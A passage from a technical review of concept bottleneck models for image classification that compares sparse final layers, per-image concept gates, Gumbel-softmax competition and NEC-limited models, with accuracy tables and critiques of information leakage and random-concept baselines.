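Five such edits, which make up the ten changed weights described earlier, raised accuracy on the 50,000 validation images from 71.98 to 72.02 per cent. The overall gain is tiny, but the edits affected only ten classes with 500 images between them, and accuracy on those images rose by 4.2 points. The five were the edits the researchers had found to be beneficial on validation images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

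Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because the people who edited their models didn't see the results until they had finished. They trained models on biased data in which, for example, every photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, and tested them on keyboard photographs without cats. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per model.

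| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Deleting random concepts from the ten | 60.4% |
| Deleting the concepts people chose | 71.9% |
| Deleting the best concepts, chosen using test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on data without the bias | 82.4% |

All thirty participants improved accuracy on average across the nine models they edited. This is good evidence that people can audit a class rule, at least when the fault is as obvious as "cat" in the rule for keyboards. Neither group of researchers repeated its edits on a dense layer. Deleting "cat" would probably achieve less there, because "whiskers", "fur" and many other concepts could keep small weights that have the same effect.

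### Five features per class

Thirty weights per class is still a lot to compare across classes, especially when the weights differ in size. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives each class exactly five features, all with a weight of 1, so the score of a class is the sum of its five activations, with no bias. QPM is not strictly a CBM, because its features are learned and have no names, but its final layer is an extreme case of sparse weights.

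QPM chooses a set F of 50 features from the 2,048 in a trained ResNet-50, and a set S_k of five of them for each class k, by maximising

$$\sum_k \sum_{j \in S_k} a_{kj} \;-\; \sum_{i,j \in F} r_{ij} \;+\; \sum_{j \in F} l_j$$

where a_kj is the correlation between feature j and membership of class k, r_ij measures how similar two features are, and l_j favours features that respond to a small part of the image. No two classes may have the same five features. The researchers then fix this assignment and train the network further, so that the features adapt to it.

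| Model (ResNet-50) | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet | Features in use on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 |
| GLM-SAGA, five features per class on average | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 |

The SLDD-Model, an earlier model from the same group, selects its features with GLM-SAGA but then trains the network further, and it closes most of the gap between GLM-SAGA and QPM. QPM's new way of choosing features therefore accounts for only the smaller part of its large lead. Five features per class appear to be enough if the network can adapt to them, but far too few on ImageNet without that adaptation.

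With GLM-SAGA, the classes' short feature lists still add up to 809 different features on CUB. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* likewise found that most concepts stay in use in a CBM with sparse weights. QPM limits the total to 50 features, which forces classes to share features and makes the classes easy to compare. For example, its rules for Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one feature, for the head.

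### Images that do not fit the rule

QPM misclassifies a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photograph where the dog's head is not visible. The mistake illustrates an objection by Panousis and colleagues, that one fixed list of concepts per class can't suit every image of the class.

How the L1 penalty works supports their expectation that it would remove concepts needed for only a few images. It penalizes a weight by the same amount however many images the concept helps with, but the reduction in error is averaged over all the training images.

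The objection is weaker when the lists are longer. Images of the same class can get different explanations even though the weights are fixed, because each concept's contribution also depends on its activation. If the male of a bird species has a red head and the female a brown one, a list of thirty concepts has room for both colors, and the one that applies to a given photograph can contribute more to its explanation, while a list of five may have to leave one out.

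Norrenbrock and colleagues count the Doberman mistake in favour of a fixed list because it was predictable. Anyone who had read the two rules would know that the model can't tell these breeds apart without the head, and could decide in advance not to trust it on photographs that don't show it. If the model chose its concepts afresh for each image, it might have recognised this dog another way, but nobody could have listed beforehand what it would rely on. Predictability is a strong reason for someone who has to approve a model before it is used to accept a rule that fits some images badly.

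## Sparse activations: Concept Discovery Models

A Concept Discovery Model selects concepts separately for each image instead of using a fixed list for each class. Its final layer is dense, so only the concept activations are sparse. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos introduced the model in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* and later built their coarse-to-fine model on it. On most datasets, selecting concepts also improves accuracy. This gain is odd because removing concepts takes information away from the final layer, unless the choice of which concepts to remove adds some.

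### A gate for every concept

The model uses a frozen copy of CLIP, and the activation S_j of concept j is again the cosine similarity between the image's vector h, called its embedding, and the phrase's vector. A mask Z_j, which is 0 or 1, then removes the concept or lets it through, and the score of class k is

$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, Z_j\, S_j$$

Each Z_j is the result of a weighted coin toss, which statisticians call a Bernoulli sample. It comes up 1 with probability

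$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-v_j \cdot h)}$$

where v_j is a vector of learned weights for concept j. If the product v_j · h is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is −4.6, the probability is 0.01. The gate therefore depends on the whole image embedding and not on the activation S_j. Because CLIP is frozen, training only has to learn W and the vectors v_j.

A coin toss gives the training procedure no direction to go in, for the same reason that an L0 count doesn't. During training the model therefore uses a smooth substitute,

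$$Z_j = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\ell_j + L)/\tau)}, \qquad \ell_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}, \quad L = \log\frac{U}{1-U}$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ, the temperature, is 0.1. With p_j at 0.5, a U of 0.6 gives a mask value of 0.98 and a U of 0.4 gives 0.02, so the values are nearly always close to 0 or 1 but still have a slope. The paper prints log p_j in place of ℓ_j. That is probably a slip, since a gate with a probability of 1 would then open only about half the time.

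After training, the model randomly samples whether each concept is on or off according to its probability, so the same photograph can get a different explanation on a second run. Panousis and colleagues removed this randomness in the coarse-to-fine model by counting a concept as active whenever its probability is above 0.05.

### What an open gate costs

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on open gates:

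$$\text{CE} + \beta \sum_j \left[ p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\alpha} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\alpha} \right]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual error for a classifier. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p_j is from a target probability α, called the prior. Both α and β are 0.0001. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* prints a minus sign in front of β, but the sign has to be plus if the cross-entropy is an error to be minimised, because a minus sign would push the gates away from the prior.

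Before scaling by β, the penalty is about 3.91 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) for a gate that opens with a probability of 0.5, 0.036 for one with a probability of 0.01, and 9.21 for one that always opens. After scaling, a gate that always opens adds only 0.0009 to the loss, which the concept offsets if it raises the probability of the correct class from 50.00 to 50.05 per cent. Even 314 such gates add 0.29, which is offset by raising that probability from 50 to 67 per cent. The penalty is therefore weak enough for hundreds of concepts to stay active.

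Concept Discovery Models penalize active concepts separately for each image. A concept that is active for one photograph adds to the loss for that photograph only, so a gate can keep rare concepts that an L1 penalty on the weights would probably remove.

### Accuracy and the number of concepts left

The researchers tested the model with two versions of CLIP, one based on a ResNet-50 and one on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used the concept lists from the label-free model. The retained share is averaged over images, and the last column converts it into a number of concepts.

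| Backbone and dataset | Concepts in the list | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Retained share | Active concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 81.90% | 86.50% | 2.55% | 3 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 824 | 63.40% | 67.60% | 9.30% | 77 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 211 | 64.70% | 72.26% | 21.3% | 45 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 2,202 | 52.90% | 52.70% | 8.28% | 182 |
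| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.20% | 72.20% | 8.53% | 384 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.45% | 95.30% | 1.69% | 2 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 824 | 79.00% | 80.50% | 3.38% | 28 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 211 | 75.10% | 79.50% | 13.4% | 28 |
| ViT-B/16, Places365 | 2,202 | 54.40% | 52.58% | 8.00% | 176 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 4,505 | 77.90% | 79.30% | 6.96% | 314 |

Accuracy rises in eight of the ten comparisons and falls on Places365 with both backbones. The comparisons are clean because each keeps the backbone and concepts the same.

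An explanation can be long even when the model keeps only a small share of the concepts. For one ImageNet photograph, it kept 4.82 per cent, or about 217 of 4,505. For one bird, it kept 24.05 per cent, which the paper gives as about 53 of 211, though 51 is closer. Both counts are well above the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, so a reader would again see a chart of the few largest contributions and an "others" bar.

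Whether sparse activations give a shorter explanation than sparse weights depends on the dataset. The label-free model has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On CIFAR-10, the mask leaves two or three concepts per image, which is easier to read. On ImageNet, it leaves more than 300, and each of them contributes to the score of every class.

### Comparison with the label-free model

The masked model outperforms the label-free model most when it uses ViT-B/16, a stronger backbone than any in the label-free experiments. The ResNet-50 results are a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where both models use the same CLIP ResNet-50 and the same concepts, the masked model leads by 0.1 and about 2.4 percentage points.

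On the other datasets, the backbones had different training. The masked model leads by 0.2 points on ImageNet, where the label-free model used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It leads by 9 points on Places365, but it also does so without the mask, so the lead comes from CLIP. On CUB, the label-free model leads by about 2 points, using a ResNet-18 backbone that was smaller but trained on birds.

Even the two CIFAR results don't isolate the effect of sparsifying activations rather than weights, because the models also compute their activations differently. The label-free model learns a projection, while the masked model takes its activations straight from CLIP. With a dense final layer, the label-free model is slightly more accurate than the masked model on both datasets. At most, these figures support the claim that sparse activations can be about as accurate as sparse weights on the same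 backbone.

### A second path from image to class

The mask can raise accuracy because it makes the model non-linear. Without the mask, the model is only a linear classifier on CLIP's embedding, because each activation is a linear function of the embedding and the final layer is linear too. With the mask, each concept contributes the product of two quantities computed from the same embedding, as in the gated linear units used in ordinary neural networks.

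The gates can therefore carry class information that the activations lack. Suppose a model for two bird species has two concepts, "red head" and "long beak", and both have an activation of 0.22 for every photograph, so the activations can't distinguish the species. The "red head" gate could still learn to open only for species A, and the "long beak" gate only for species B. If "red head" has a weight of 10 for A, "long beak" has a weight of 10 for B and the other weights are zero, a photograph of species A gets a score of 2.2 for A and 0 for B, which gives the correct species a probability of 90 per cent. The explanation would consist of one concept, "red head", even if neither species has a red head.

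In practice, CLIP similarities vary little. When Panousis and colleagues divided the bird photographs into patches, 89 per cent of the similarities they counted between patches and concepts were between 0.20 and 0.25. Closing a gate changes such an activation by more than 0.2, several times the usual difference between patches.

The coarse-to-fine experiments also include single-level models, which show when the mask helps. All the models use ViT-B/16. The concepts for whole images are class names, and those for patches are attributes such as colours and shapes. The SUN dataset has 717 kinds of scene.

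| | Linear classifier on CLIP's embedding | Concepts without mask | Concepts with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, whole images | 81.90% | 80.30% | 78.90% |
| SUN, whole images | 65.80% | 66.25% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet, whole images | 79.40% | 75.22% | 76.55% |
| CUB, patches | 47.80% | 39.05% | 59.62% |
| SUN, patches | 46.00% | 37.00% | 42.30% |
| ImageNet, patches | 62.85% | 49.20% | 58.20% |

The mask lowers accuracy in the first two rows, where the concept scores alone do about as well as the full embedding. It raises accuracy in the other four, where the concept scores alone do at least 4 points worse. We would expect this pattern if the gates restore information that the concept scores leave out. On the patches of CUB, the masked model beats the linear classifier by almost 12 points. A model linear in the embedding would be unlikely to do that, so much of the gain probably comes from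 the non-linear gates.

The earlier results fit this explanation too. CLIP's ResNet-50 represents an image with 1,024 numbers, and a shorter list of concepts can't preserve all of them. The mask adds between 4.2 and 7.6 points on the three datasets with fewer than 1,024 concepts, but at most 1 point on the two with more. Those two datasets also have far more training images, which could partly explain the smaller gains.

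Most of the accuracy gain on CUB seems to come from having gates at all, and closing more of them reduces it. Six runs with ViT-B/16 under different settings kept between 14 and 38 per cent of the concepts. The run that kept the most was the most accurate, at 82.2 per cent, and the run that kept the fewest was the least accurate, at 79.7 per cent. All six were well above the 75.1 per cent of the model without a mask. A more benign explanation, that removing irrelevant concepts prevents overfitting, is plausible because CUB has only about 5,900 training images, but it doesn't explain why the run that kept the fewest concepts was the least accurate.

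This doesn't prove that the gates encode the class in practice. One could test this directly by replacing every similarity with the same constant and measuring how accurate the model remains, but neither paper does. The training loss gives little reassurance, because it rewards a gate for helping to predict the class and for staying closed, but not for opening only when the concept is visible.

### The case against L1, and the coarse-to-fine model

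In the coarse-to-fine paper, Panousis and colleagues explain why they prefer gates to an L1 penalty on the weights. They object that the penalty gives each class a rigid rule and requires picking a sparsity level by hand. It also usually requires fitting the final layer separately, after the concept layer is finished, whereas the gates and the final layer train together. Finally, they see no clear way to apply an L1 penalty to the model they wanted to build, which has two linked levels and two prediction errors.

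The point about training is fair, but the gates also need hand-picked settings. On CUB, changing α, β and the learning rate more than doubled the share of concepts retained. In one pair of runs, making β ten times smaller should have let more gates open, but it reduced the share from 16.1 to 14.1 per cent. The first paper does use the same α and β for all five datasets, but those settings leave two concepts on CIFAR-10 and 314 on ImageNet. Someone who fits a sparse final layer can instead ask for about thirty weights per class and get them.

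The coarse-to-fine model has one set of gates for the whole image and another for its parts. It divides the image into 16 patches, enlarges each one and runs it through CLIP as a separate image. The whole-image concepts are again class names, and each comes with a set of attributes. An attribute can be active for a patch only if its gate for that patch is open and at least one active class name has that attribute. The final layer uses each patch's active attributes to score the classes, and a class's final score is its highest across the patches.

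Linking the levels raises patch-based accuracy from 59.6 to 73.2 per cent on CUB, from 42.3 to 57.1 on SUN and from 58.2 to 78.5 on ImageNet. Panousis and colleagues attribute this to context, since the whole image indicates which attributes are relevant. But the context consists of class names, so the first set of gates can act as a shortlist of likely answers. The ImageNet result is 15.6 points above that of a linear classifier on the same patches, and much of that difference probably comes from the shortlist. The explanation then lists attributes of the patches, although the whole image has already narrowed down the class.

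The researchers checked the selected concepts against the human labels in CUB and SUN using the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either. For individual CUB photographs, the coarse-to-fine model averages 17.6 per cent, equivalent to two lists of 30 concepts with 9 in common. The single-level mask on whole images averages 9.5 per cent. When the concepts are compared with the attributes of each species instead of each photograph, the figures are 32.5 and 17.2 per cent. This second comparison favours the coarse-to-fine model, because its list of which attributes belong to which species comes from the same dataset.

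An index of 17.6 per cent means that most of the concepts on the two lists don't match. Still, a further experiment gives some support to sparse activations. Lowering the prior α from 1 to 0.0001 reduced the share of attributes retained from 43.7 to 29.8 per cent, while the index rose from 15.6 to 17.6 per cent for photographs and from 25.0 to 32.5 per cent for species. Removing concepts at random would lower the index, so the stronger penalty seems to have removed mainly wrong ones. Accuracy on patches also rose by 4 points.

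The gates still depend on more than a concept's CLIP similarity to the image. For patches, they opened most often for concepts with middling similarity. Panousis and colleagues suggest that the model uses these less similar concepts because telling the classes apart requires a more varied set. That may help accuracy, but it means that an active concept is one that helps the model classify the image, and a person may not be able to see it in the photograph.

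### Competition instead of gates

*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) encourages sparse activations by making concepts compete with each other. Its model, Sparse-CBM, also starts from CLIP's similarities, but uses the larger ViT-L/14. It passes them through a square layer, which outputs a list of the same length, and then through a dense final layer. The two layers train at the same time with separate losses. The final layer learns from the class labels, and the square layer learns from a contrastive loss that is similar to CLIP's and needs no labels.

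The competition comes from Gumbel-softmax. To pick one option at random with given probabilities, one can take the logarithm of each probability, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution and choose the largest result. Choosing the largest gives no useful gradient for training, so Gumbel-softmax divides the results by a temperature and applies softmax. Without the random numbers, values of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, but 99.3, 0.7 and almost 0 per cent at a temperature of 0.2. Semenov and colleagues start training at a high temperature and gradually lower it, so that the loss increasingly favours a single winner. By contrast, Panousis-type gates can open for any number of concepts at once.

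They compared this loss with the plain contrastive loss and with an L1 penalty on the weights of the square layer. The linear classifier in the last row uses CLIP's similarities between the image and the class names.

| Model (ViT-L/14) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax (Sparse-CBM) | 91.2% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 41.3% | 71.6% |
| L1 on the square layer | 85.1% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 40.9% | 71.0% |
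| Contrastive loss only | 84.8% | 68.5% | 67.0% | 40.2% | 70.2% |
| Linear classifier | 96.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 48.3% | 83.9% |

Semenov and colleagues conclude that sparse activations improve accuracy. The first three rows share a backbone and a list of concepts, so the training method does affect accuracy, especially on CUB. It is less certain that sparsity is the cause. The softmax is part of the loss and doesn't set any activation to exactly zero, and the paper illustrates sparsity with charts of the ten highest concepts but doesn't report how many are active. Some concentration on fewer concepts may help, but accuracy fell when the researchers made the samples fully one-hot, with a single 1 and the rest zeros.

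The comparison with the label-free model again involves different backbones. Sparse-CBM wins on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB but loses on ImageNet and Places365, despite its larger network. CUB has 4.6 concepts per class in Semenov and colleagues' lists and shows the largest gain over the plain contrastive loss, while Places365 has 7.9 and shows the smallest. This doesn't support their suggestion that sparsity helps more when there are many concepts per class. They leave open how well a model would work if its final layer were sparse too.

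## Counting weights per class: VLG-CBM and information leakage

With enough concepts, random words work about as well as carefully chosen ones, so high accuracy is no evidence that a CBM relies on what its concepts mean. Yet researchers judge most CBMs by accuracy, assuming that a model can classify well only if its concepts are relevant. One response to this problem is to limit how many concepts each class may use and compare models at the same limit.

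### Random words that classify birds

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared lists of concepts for the 200 bird species in CUB. One list contained attributes written by GPT-3, and another random phrases of one to five words from the whole English vocabulary. The activations were CLIP similarities, and a dense linear layer used them to predict the species. With 512 concepts, the random phrases were as accurate as the attributes. Their accuracy fell only a little with 256 concepts, but sharply with 64.

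A third list combined random colours with the word "wings". It did worse than random phrases when the lists were long and better when they were short. Yan and colleagues suspect that the vectors of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions. Their version of CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, and similarities to 512 unrelated directions preserve all of that information. A long list of phrases like "red wings" and "yellow wings" preserves less because their vectors are similar, but each phrase describes something a bird can have.

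They responded by shortening the list of attributes. Their method learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes, then replaces each vector with the closest attribute generated by GPT-3. It reached 60.3 per cent accuracy on CUB with 32 attributes, compared with 60.9 per cent for the model of Yang and colleagues with 200.

### Why random concepts work

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a related result for a concept layer made of random numbers. Let z be the d features that the backbone computes for an image, and let f(z) = w · z + b be any linear classifier's score for one class. Each of k random "concepts" is a weighted sum of the features, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. A linear final layer then imitates f as closely as it can from the k concept scores. On average over random concept layers, the squared error E(k) of the best imitation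 satisfies

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2, & k<d\\[4pt] 0, & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, the factor 1 − k/d is 0.75 for 128 random concepts, 0.5 for 256 and zero for 512.

The proof treats w as a vector in d dimensions. The random concepts span k of those dimensions, and the final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies within them. Because the concepts are equally likely to point in any direction, the part outside accounts on average for (d − k)/d of the squared length of w. Once k reaches d, no part of w lies outside, and the final layer can undo the random mixing and recover every feature.

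The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can be much smaller if the features vary mainly in a few directions. A model also predicts correctly whenever the right class scores highest, even if the scores are somewhat inaccurate. Both facts may help explain why 256 random phrases did nearly as well as 512.

The proof also needs a dense final layer. Suppose two uncorrelated features, z₁ and z₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a class's score is z₁. Two random concepts are c₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and c₂ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂. The sum 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ equals z₁ exactly, but it uses both concepts. If the class may use only one, the best choice is 0.8c₂, which leaves an average squared error of 0.36. With 512 features, five random concepts capture on average only 1 per cent of the squared length of w. A sparse layer can capture more by picking the best five for each class, but the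 theorem no longer guarantees that it can reproduce every classifier.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}(W)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\}$$

C is the number of classes, and the term in the second sum is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. To reach a given NEC, they fit the final layer with GLM-SAGA at 50 penalty strengths, take the result with the closest NEC, and delete the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target.

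VLG-CBM reports two accuracies. ANEC-5 is the accuracy at an NEC of 5, chosen because a person can easily inspect five concepts. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Because NEC is an average, a few classes can have many more than five weights even at an NEC of 5.

When the final layer is dense, NEC equals the total number of concepts. The model of Yan and colleagues has a dense layer, so an NEC of 5 leaves it five concepts for all 200 bird species, and its accuracy falls to 3.6 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues see this as a weakness of dense layers. But the same limit allows a sparse model up to 1,000 concepts on this dataset, so it constrains the dense model far more.

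### Concept labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM (Vision-Language-Guided CBM) gets its concepts from a language model in the same way as the label-free model, but learns to recognise them using Grounding DINO instead of CLIP similarities. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. Srivastava and colleagues keep boxes with a confidence above 0.15 and drop concepts that the detector never finds, to remove non-visual ones such as "loud music". An image's label for a concept is 1 if a box remains and 0 if not.

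A linear concept layer on the backbone's features then learns to predict each of these labels as a separate yes-or-no question. Some training images are cropped to a single box and labelled with only that box's concept, though on CUB this adds only 0.1 points of accuracy. The model standardises the concept scores and fits a sparse final layer with GLM-SAGA, as the label-free model does.

Measured against human labels on CUB, the detector found 97 per cent of the concepts present, but only 72 per cent of its detections were correct.

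A more serious problem is that Srivastava and colleagues ask the detector only about concepts listed for the image's own class. Suppose "black wings" is on the crow's list but not the blackbird's. Every blackbird then gets a 0 for "black wings", however visible its wings are, and the concept layer learns to use "black wings" to separate crows from blackbirds. This is information leakage, and it comes from the training labels. A low NEC wouldn't prevent it, because one concept that appears on a single class's list may be enough to identify the class. They don't measure how much of their model's accuracy comes from this leakage.

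### Accuracy at five concepts per class

The table compares VLG-CBM with the label-free model and with an untrained random concept layer. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Backbone and dataset | Random, ANEC-5 | Random, ANEC-avg | Label-free, ANEC-5 | Label-free, ANEC-avg | VLG-CBM, ANEC-5 | VLG-CBM, ANEC-avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 77.45 | 84.05 | 85.43 | 88.55 | 88.63 |
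| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 47.21 | 56.52 | 62.24 | 65.73 | 66.48 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CUB | 25.37 | 40.13 | 31.35 | 52.70 | 60.38 | 66.03 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18.04 | 39.63 | 52.88 | 62.24 | 59.74 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-18 trained on birds, CUB | 68.91 | 73.44 | 53.51 | 69.11 | 75.79 | 75.82 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ImageNet | 41.49 | 61.97 | 60.30 | 67.92 | 73.15 | 73.98 |

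On Places365, VLG-CBM reaches 41.8 per cent at an NEC of 5 and the random layer 17.6.

Srivastava and colleagues also plotted CIFAR-10 accuracy against NEC. At a high NEC, even the random layer comes close to the best accuracy. As NEC falls, the random layer and the label-free model lose accuracy, while VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changes. They conclude that keeping NEC low controls leakage, so accuracy reflects the meaning of the concepts.

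The results on CUB with the bird-trained backbone contradict this. At an NEC of 5, the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points. The backbone had already learned to separate these species, and the random layer has 512 directions available for each class, while the label-free model has only about 210 concepts. A low NEC makes random concepts less accurate, but it doesn't ensure that meaningful concepts do better. The random layer also reaches 41 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1 per cent, so even five meaningless scores per class can carry a lot of information about the class.

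In each row, VLG-CBM and the label-free model use the same backbone and the same type of final layer, so VLG-CBM's lead comes from the detector's labels and the filtering of the concept list. Part of that lead may be due to the class-dependent labels. Both models have sparse weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether sparse weights work better than sparse activations.

NEC limits the use of concepts but doesn't measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a direct measure for datasets with true concept labels. It orders the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trains two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first few concepts, one using the true concept labels and the other using the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the model leaks.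 It repeats the comparison, adding more concepts from the list each time.

### Explanations at a low NEC

When a model has only five weights per class, there is almost nothing left to show in an "others" bar. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class. This changed only 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's predictions, because that model already had an NEC of 5. It changed 49 per cent of the label-free model's predictions and 81 per cent of those from Yang and colleagues' model, neither of which had a limit on NEC.

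VLG-CBM also relies less on the absence of concepts. Among the top five reasons for each prediction on CUB, 0.56 per cent were of the form "not X", compared with 23 per cent for the label-free model. On average, annotators slightly preferred VLG-CBM's top five concepts to the label-free model's, with a score of 3.33 on a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM.

Setting most weights to zero doesn't by itself make an explanation sensible. With an NEC of 5, the model of Yang and colleagues explains its prediction for one bird mainly by the concept "closely related to the goldfinch", which nobody can see in a photograph. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the other models still give inaccurate explanations when limited to the same NEC.

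### Flexible CBM

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses NEC to compare its model with earlier ones at about 30 weights per class. The model generates its weights instead of storing a separate one for every concept and class. A small neural network called a hypernetwork takes CLIP's text vector for a concept and produces that concept's weights for all the classes, so a user can replace the whole concept list without building a new final layer.

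The model makes the hypernetwork's dense weights sparse with a version of sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from all of a class's weights and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to τ, a learned temperature. If the weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, a τ of 1 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a τ of 0.1 gives 0.1, 0 and 0. A lower temperature therefore keeps fewer concepts. The paper describes the opposite effect, but its algorithm and its training schedule, which lowers τ until NEC is below 30, match the example.

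| Model, with NEC near 30 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 64.6% | 56.9% | 48.9% | 66.0% |
| Coarse-to-fine, ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 64.3% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| Flexible, ResNet-50 | 85.6% | 64.8% | 63.5% | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Label-free, ViT-L/14 | 97.2% | 82.0% | 75.4% | 50.5% | 79.7% |
| Coarse-to-fine, ViT-L/14 | 96.4% | 82.3% | 79.6% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
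| Flexible, ViT-L/14 | 97.2% | 83.6% | 80.5% | 51.4% | 80.6% |

Flexible CBM clearly beats the label-free model on CUB. With ResNet-50, the two differ by less than 0.6 points on the other datasets, about as much as Flexible CBM's own results vary between training runs. Accuracy rises only slightly when Du and colleagues increase NEC to 50, 100 or the full list, with the largest gain on Places365.

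The comparison didn't include VLG-CBM. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and only five weights per class, VLG-CBM has a reported accuracy of 88.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 65.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, both higher than Flexible CBM's with about 30 weights per class. These results come from separate experiments, but the way a model learns its concepts seems to matter more on these datasets than 25 extra weights per class.

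Replacing the concept list without retraining works well on some datasets and badly on others. When Du and colleagues swapped in a list from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, accuracy with ViT-L/14 fell from 97.2 to 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5 to 23.1 per cent on CUB. The model misclassified one Indigo Bunting, a blue bird, because the new list contained no concept with the word "blue". Fine-tuning for one pass through the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.

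### Making the concept layer non-linear

A limit on NEC removes the dense final layer that the theorem needs. Another approach targets the theorem's assumption that concept scores are a linear function of the features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the label-free model's two linear layers merge into one linear classifier on the features, as do those of a Concept Discovery Model without its mask. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their linear CBM scored over 85 per cent with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and also with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

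The CBM-Suite framework adds a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU is inside the concept encoder, between two linear layers that compute the concept scores, although the paper's abstract places the non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier. With this encoder, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points. In the linear version, the choice of concepts makes almost no difference to accuracy.

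Tapli and colleagues overstate the effect of the ReLU when they conclude that it forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The encoder's second linear layer comes after the ReLU, so it can still merge with the linear final layer as before. With enough concepts, the classifier can then use the encoder's hidden features directly. Random strings probably do worse because the encoder learns its hidden features by predicting the strings' scores, which are poor training targets. Even after the 25-point drop, accuracy with these meaningless strings is about 60 per cent.

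The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0 to 82.3 per cent. To recover some accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the final layer to match the scores of a linear classifier fitted directly to the backbone's features, which raises accuracy to 85.6 per cent. But by the theorem, random concepts can also imitate such a classifier, so this training may encourage leakage. The researchers acknowledge that models trained this way need further checks for it.

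CBM-Suite also tests a list of concepts before training. It computes the entropy of an image's 100 highest activations, which is low when a few concepts dominate. With SAIL, a CLIP-like model that matches images to text, the entropy on ImageNet100 is 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, the relevant and Roman law lists both score 4.48, and on CUB the Roman law list scores slightly better than the birds' own attributes. So the test depends heavily on which model produces the activations.

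A concept selector breaks the linearity assumption more directly, because it acts on the concept scores. The selector in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* subtracts a learned threshold from each activation and sets negative results to zero. In the example with two features, an image with z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1 has concept scores of 1.1 and −0.2, and one with z₁ = 0.1 and z₂ = 1.3 has scores of 1.1 and −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the selector turns both pairs into 1.1 and 0. Any final layer then gives both images the same output, although their values of z₁ differ.

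The gates may still leak class information, as they may in Concept Discovery Models. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the same work, tests whether random concepts still do well behind a selector.

### What NEC does not count

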